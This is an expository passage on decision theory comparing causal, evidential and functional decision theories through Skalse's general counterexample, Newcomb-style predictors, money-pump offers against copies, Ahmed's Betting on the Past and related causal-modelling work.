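Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. Skalse (2021) argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that no theory can do this against every rival.

Call the theory under test XDT. An agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes left the opaque one empty if XDT permits taking it in this very problem, and otherwise put $2,000 in it. The agent knows this. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one choice, which leaves three cases:

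| What XDT permits | Opaque box contains | XDT's follower gets | Someone following a different theory could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the third case, an agent who follows XDT may happen to do as well as anyone can, but XDT doesn't guarantee it. Adding a rule that forbids the opaque box doesn't help, because that creates a new theory, and someone can set up the boxes against that theory too. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's initial beliefs, the rule for filling the box can also take those beliefs into account.

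In the version built against FDT, FDT recommends the transparent box because, by its reasoning, the opaque box would be empty if the recommendation were different. An agent that follows FDT therefore gets $1,000. A CDT agent that knows what FDT recommends can infer that the opaque box is full, and gets $2,000.

Two-boxers can't use their usual excuse that they were given worse options, because every agent finds the same boxes with the same contents. The organiser only has to work out what XDT recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to follow it, and doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

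### Is the problem fair, and is it the same problem?

Skalse finds it hard to state a principle that would exclude the problem as unfair. It has a winning choice, and the payoff depends on which box the agent takes, whatever theory the agent follows. Yudkowsky and Soares had noticed a similar difficulty. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would, so she can't avoid the punishment. They call this unfair to her, and would compare her result with a CDT agent's in a game that punishes acting like that CDT agent. They admit that they have no general method for translating one game into the other.

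Schwarz and MacAskill doubt that a neutral definition of fairness exists. A causal decision theorist can say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the result depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control.

Perhaps the two agents face different problems, even though they see the same boxes. An agent that knows it follows XDT and an agent that follows another theory have different beliefs about how their own choices are connected to the contents. Skalse distinguishes problems that are physically the same, problems that look the same to the agents, and problems in which the agents have the same beliefs. If agents must have the same beliefs to face the same problem, comparing these two agents' winnings doesn't count against XDT. But then it would also be wrong to compare a one-boxer with a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem if each knows its own theory, because each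 can foresee its choice and infer what is in the box.

A defender of XDT could also say that taking the smaller sum is right. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and if it recommended the opaque box, they would get nothing. But someone who follows a different theory and takes the $2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake either, so the right choice would depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

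### Why the schema doesn't exploit every theory

An agent that follows XDT pays nothing to take part and can't lose money. The organiser doesn't profit from the agent either, so at worst the agent earns less than someone else.

A small change to the problem could make the agent lose money. Suppose the agent already owns the $1,000, and a seller offers it the opaque box for that price. If XDT permits the purchase, the box is empty, and a follower who buys it loses $1,000. If XDT forbids the purchase, the box contains $2,000, and the follower keeps its money but misses a profit. In that case, the seller loses $1,000 to any customer who follows a different theory and buys the box. Skalse's argument shows that followers of any theory can miss a profit that followers of some other theory would collect, but an agent whose theory forbids this purchase loses nothing.

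## Losses without an adversarial predictor

Arif Ahmed built several of the cases against CDT, but he has called Newcomb's problem a "science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face. Against this view, Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that people could profit from setting up cases where CDT agents volunteer to lose money.

The strength of this reply depends on how easy the exploit is to run. A seller of boxes needs forecasts that are better than guessing and stakes high enough to cover their cost. She also needs customers who follow CDT even when that means buying a box that is probably empty, and most people would presumably refuse.

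### How predictable people are

Leaving out draws, people who played the rock-paper-scissors program that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention won 38% of the time and lost 62%.

Suppose the program's owner pays players $6 for each win and charges them $5 for each loss. Each move beats one of the program's three possible moves and loses to another. So whatever a player believes about the program's next move, the expected values of the player's three moves add up to $6 − $5 = $1, and the best of them is worth at least 33 cents. A CDT player therefore accepts. At the program's usual rate of success, the player loses an average of 79 cents per round, excluding draws. An EDT player who thinks the program's record applies to them declines.

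The record is not evidence that the losers were following CDT, which would explain only their willingness to bet. They lost because their moves had patterns, and an evidentialist with the same patterns would have lost just as often. Someone who rolled a die to choose each move would break even at equal stakes, whatever their decision theory.

A causal decision theorist could say that predictable players aren't following CDT, because following CDT requires outthinking the opponent or behaving randomly enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that a deterministic program then couldn't follow CDT if anyone else had its source code. In principle, an atom-by-atom copy would make any other physical agent that chooses deterministically just as predictable.

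In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, and then a version of Newcomb's problem worth about a dollar. They told the participants that a program from MIT, which had been very successful so far, had used their earlier answers to predict their choices, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but the psychologists later found a simple rule, using only the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. The statistician Radford Neal points out in *When to take one box, when to take two* that these figures are probably too high, because the psychologists chose the rule using the same 40 people.

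### A Newcomb predictor that could exist

Neal describes how a predictor could do this properly with present-day methods. She sorts people into groups by ordinary facts such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have studied philosophy. She then finds out how often the people in each group take one box. In one of Neal's examples there are two groups:

| | Share of all people | Share of the group who one-box | How often she predicts one-boxing |
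|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 55% | 100% |

If the predictor always predicted the more common choice in each group, she would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Neal wants a single accuracy figure that participants can rely on whatever they choose. The predictor therefore sometimes predicts one-boxing at random for people in Group 1, which makes her correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

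People's answers to a hypothetical question may not match their behaviour when a million dollars is at stake, so it is hard to find out what they would do. Neal's predictor therefore lies to her first participants. She tells them that she already has a certain accuracy, and perhaps bribes others to say that she predicted their choices correctly. If the results show that she can't reach that accuracy, she claims a lower figure to new people, and repeats this until she finds one she can achieve. She can then tell later participants her accuracy truthfully and give them real evidence for it.

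The participants must not know too much about the predictor's method. Neal discusses a published story in which an oracle asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. EDT then agrees with CDT that she should take both, as it does for an agent that has read its own brain scan.

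Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes in all realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. A participant who couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation should then take one box, even under CDT, because the simulation's choice causes the box to be filled or left empty. According to Neal, Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance requires such a simulator.

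An accuracy of 77% would be more than enough for a seller of boxes, who needs to be right only slightly more than 50% of the time. But Neal's method works because groups of people differ in their opinions about Newcomb's problem, and few people have opinions about whether to buy B1 or B2. The seller would have to find groups that lean towards one box. She would also have to keep customers from learning how she classifies them, since a buyer who knew her forecast could buy the other box and profit.

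### Copies in place of a forecast

A seller can profit without a forecast if she has two customers who think exactly alike. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program run on separate machines with identical inputs. She offers each copy a left ticket or a right ticket for $1. A ticket pays $3 unless the other copy bought the same one. Each copy may decline, and each knows the rules and that the other is a copy.

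| | Other copy buys left | Other copy buys right | Other copy declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy left | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy right | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The payoffs are the same as in Adversarial Offer, except that they depend on the other copy's purchase instead of the seller's forecast. Neither copy can influence the other, so under CDT at least one ticket has an expected value 50 cents above its price, as one of the boxes did. Each copy therefore buys a ticket, and because they run the same program on the same inputs, they buy the same one. Each loses $1, and the seller is certain to keep $2.

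Evidential decision theory declines because if one copy buys a ticket, the other will have bought the same one. Functional decision theory declines because it treats the two purchases as the output of one decision.

The seller has no information that her customers lack, and she needn't know which ticket they will choose. Schwarz and Lu defend CDT in other cases by arguing that a predictor may be unable to foresee how an agent's indecision will end, but this rules out that defence. The copies share whatever breaks the tie, and they would be safe only if they had separate sources of randomness. If each tossed its own coin, they would buy different tickets half the time. Each would gain 50 cents on average, so the seller would lose an average of $1 per pair.

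The copies don't have to be perfect. If they choose the same ticket with probability m, each expects to lose money when

(1 − m) × $3 < $1

which is true when m is above two thirds. At 75%, the seller makes an average of 25 cents per ticket, just as she does from boxes with forecasts that are 75% accurate. With a smaller prize, she can profit from any m above one half.

Schwarz says that pairs of CDT agents do badly in his clone game because of whom they are paired with, since a CDT agent paired with an evidentialist would gain an average of $15. This applies to the tickets as well, because a buyer whose partner declined would gain $2. But Schwarz could also say that leaving the box shut would have been even worse, and that isn't true of declining a ticket. If the other copy has bought the left ticket, buying left isn't a good response, because it costs $1 and declining costs nothing.

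The tickets also differ from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between strangers. In that game, someone who cooperates alone gets the worst result, whereas a copy that is alone in declining the tickets loses nothing. EDT and CDT agree that both strangers should defect if one's choice is no evidence about the other's. The seller makes money only if her customers are alike. If she offered the tickets to two strangers who each chose left or right independently and with equal probability, she would lose an average of $1 per pair.

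*Can you control the past?* uses a prisoner's dilemma between identical software twins to argue that an agent can "control" events it has no causal interaction with, including what its twin does. If so, each copy in the ticket game can ensure that both decline. Two-boxers will answer that a copy controls only its own purchase. Even so, each copy knows that whichever ticket it buys will lose, and CDT still recommends buying one.

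Losses like this could also arise without anyone trying to exploit the copies. Suppose two delivery trucks run the same CDT program. Each can take a slow road for free or pay a $1 toll for one of two fast roads. A fast road saves $3 worth of time, but only if the other truck isn't on it. Both trucks pay the toll and meet on the same road. The toll company charges every driver the same and may know nothing about the program. A programmer could fix the problem by giving each truck its own random numbers.

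### Betting on the past

The laws of nature can also link an agent's choice to its payoff. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes such a case, Ahmed's Betting on the Past. Suzie believes that the state of the world at any past time, together with the laws of nature, determines everything she does. She also thinks she is free in whatever sense matters for decision theory. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws, determines that she now takes Bet 2.

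| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie can't influence the distant past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether or not P is true, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, nothing determined her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out in advance, so EDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed reports that everyone he has asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, prefers Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1.

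One could object that two of the four results are impossible, so Suzie is choosing only between losing $1 and winning $1. Ahmed replies that the impossible results matter in CDT because applying the theory involves considering what would happen if she chose differently while the past stayed the same. Leaving those results out would therefore mean abandoning CDT.

Ahmed also gives a version in which the laws involve chance, to answer the objection that nobody has a free choice in a deterministic world. Suppose there is an 80% chance that condition Q held in the distant past if Suzie takes the second bet, but only a 20% chance if she takes the first. The first bet pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. The first is $2 better in either case, so CDT recommends it. But on average she would lose 20 cents by taking the first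 bet and gain 20 cents by taking the second.

This is a serious objection to CDT's advice, but a poor way to make money from CDT agents. If Suzie could also decline both bets and expected to do so, she would be sure that P was false, so Bet 1 would look worth −$1 and declining would look best. Declining is therefore ratifiable, unlike in Adversarial Offer. She would lose the dollar only if she bet while she still thought P had more than a one in eleven chance of being true.

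The bets would also be hard to settle, because nobody can examine the world of 10 million BC closely enough to check P. A bookmaker could infer whether P was true from the bet Suzie took, but then her choice would cause the payment, and CDT would recommend Bet 2.

### Holding the past and the laws fixed

Under CDT, an agent holds fixed whatever it can't influence. *Decision-making under determinism*, a post on Schwarz's blog, explains why this causes trouble in a deterministic world. The agent can't influence the past or the laws of nature, but together they determine what it does, so it can't hold both fixed and still consider doing something else.

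Many causal decision theorists follow Lewis and hold the past fixed. To imagine choosing differently, they imagine a tiny violation of the laws of nature just beforehand. For Suzie, Bet 1 then amounts to a bet that the laws will be broken.

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that a large family of decision theories can't avoid the conflict. In two problems, an agent who thinks a deterministic theory D is probably true can either raise a hand or keep it down. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises the hand.

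In the first problem, the agent bets that D is true by raising the hand and that D is false by keeping it down. In the second, the agent gets a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for keeping the hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with H in place of the full box. A causal decision theorist should want to raise the hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second.

Elga considers theories that evaluate an act by supposing that the agent does it and then averaging over the possibilities. They include EDT and most versions of CDT. If the agent supposes that it raises the hand, let a be the probability that H and D are both true, and b the probability that H is true and D is false. If it supposes that it keeps the hand down, H and D can't both be true. Let d be the probability that H is true and D is false, and f the probability that both are false. The two verdicts then require:

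- **Betting on D:** a > d + f
- **Keeping the hand down for the bonus, however small it is:** d ≥ a + b

Together these imply that a is greater than a + b + f, which is impossible because b and f can't be negative.

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) defends both verdicts. Elga's proof assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco treats the laws as a very accurate predictor and argues that an agent's beliefs change as it deliberates. The agent may therefore evaluate the two problems with different probabilities, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

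Others change CDT's assumptions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Schwarz notes that one could follow Cian Dorr, who argues that if someone in a deterministic world had acted differently, the distant past would have been different too. On this view, Suzie would take Bet 2. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* attributes the problem to the standard account of what would have happened, rather than to CDT, and suggests adding impossible worlds to that account or describing the problematic decisions differently.

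McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, argues that the facts one should hold fixed depend on the context. Suppose Fred stands on the edge of a roof and then steps back. It seems true that he would have died if he had jumped. But if someone points out that Fred would only have jumped with a net below him, it seems true that he would have lived. McNamara's version of CDT takes such differences into account, and he argues that it gives the intuitive answers in Ahmed's cases.

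Boris Kment proposes instead, in *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, that an agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with all the facts that the agent's decision doesn't affect. If Suzie evaluates Bet 1 this way, she has to assume that P is false, so she sees that the bet loses.

Kment's rule would apparently protect perfect copies from the ticket seller, since a copy can't buy the left ticket while an identical program with the same inputs buys the right one. But it doesn't seem to help the buyer in Adversarial Offer. The seller is right only 75% of the time, so the box the buyer chooses can still be full, and the buyer's usual calculation still favors buying one.

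### Slot machines that favour the reluctant

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing how often each one pays. *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* (2022) describes one in which an adversary can trick some CDT agents into making worse choices than they could. The trick works on agents that think of causation as physical processes ordered in time, but not on agents that use structural causal models, which represent causes as constraints on the sources of variation in a system. Armstrong's learning agent escaped its repeated game in a similar way, by changing its causal diagram.

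*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a greedy casino where hidden factors influence both which machine a gambler is drawn to and how often the machines pay. Suppose, for illustration, that half the gamblers are drawn to each of two machines, and that each machine pays out 10% of the time to people who are drawn to it and 50% of the time to everyone else. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 10% of the time. Gamblers who choose at random win 30% of the time on either machine, so records that don't show which machine each gambler was drawn to give no reason to prefer one. An agent that notices which machine it is drawn to and plays the other wins 50% of the time. In the published example, standard learning methods do no better than guessing.

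Suppose a play costs $1 and the prize is $5. A CDT agent that ignores its inclination values a play at 0.3 × $5, or $1.50, and pays. The machines look equally good to it. If it lets its inclination break the tie, it wins only 10% of the time and loses an average of 50 cents a play. The casino has in effect made the Adversarial Offer using statistics about gamblers rather than a forecast for each person. But the loss doesn't count against CDT if the agent could have noticed its inclination, because with that information both CDT and EDT recommend the other machine.

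### Correlations that nobody arranged

In the smoking lesion, an old objection to EDT, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. The case involves neither a predictor nor an adversary. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, points out that statisticians would call this confounding, a familiar problem in medical research. He proposes judging a decision theory by what would happen if a whole population had to follow it. If smoking is harmless and everyone treated it as evidence of the lesion, EDT would leave people worse off without anyone exploiting them, because they would give up something they enjoy and just as many would get cancer.

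A shop might profit from a similar correlation. Fusco observes that owning a Rolex is evidence that someone is rich, although buying one makes them poorer. An EDT agent that doesn't know its own wealth would still have little reason to buy one for the good news. Rich people buy expensive watches partly because they know they can afford them. The agent can't be buying for that reason, so its purchase is only weak evidence that it is rich. The correlation could cost the agent money only if wealth influenced its choice in some way the agent couldn't notice.

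The table sorts the main cases by what they need. An "organiser" is anyone who sets terms that would not otherwise exist.

| What the case needs | Cases where CDT does worse | Cases where EDT does worse |
|---|---|---|
| An organiser and a forecast of the agent's choice | Adversarial Offer, Armstrong's repeated game, Ahmed's Insurance | XOR Blackmail, Mary's baseball bets |
| An organiser and a correlation, but no forecast | Tickets for two copies, Betting on the Past, the casino if the agent can't notice its inclination | Conitzer's tickets for Sleeping Beauty, the prisoner's red lights |
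| Only a correlation | The two delivery trucks | The smoking lesion, if the agent can't notice its desire |

The organiser doesn't have to be an adversary, since an outside predictor can fill the boxes in Adversarial Offer.
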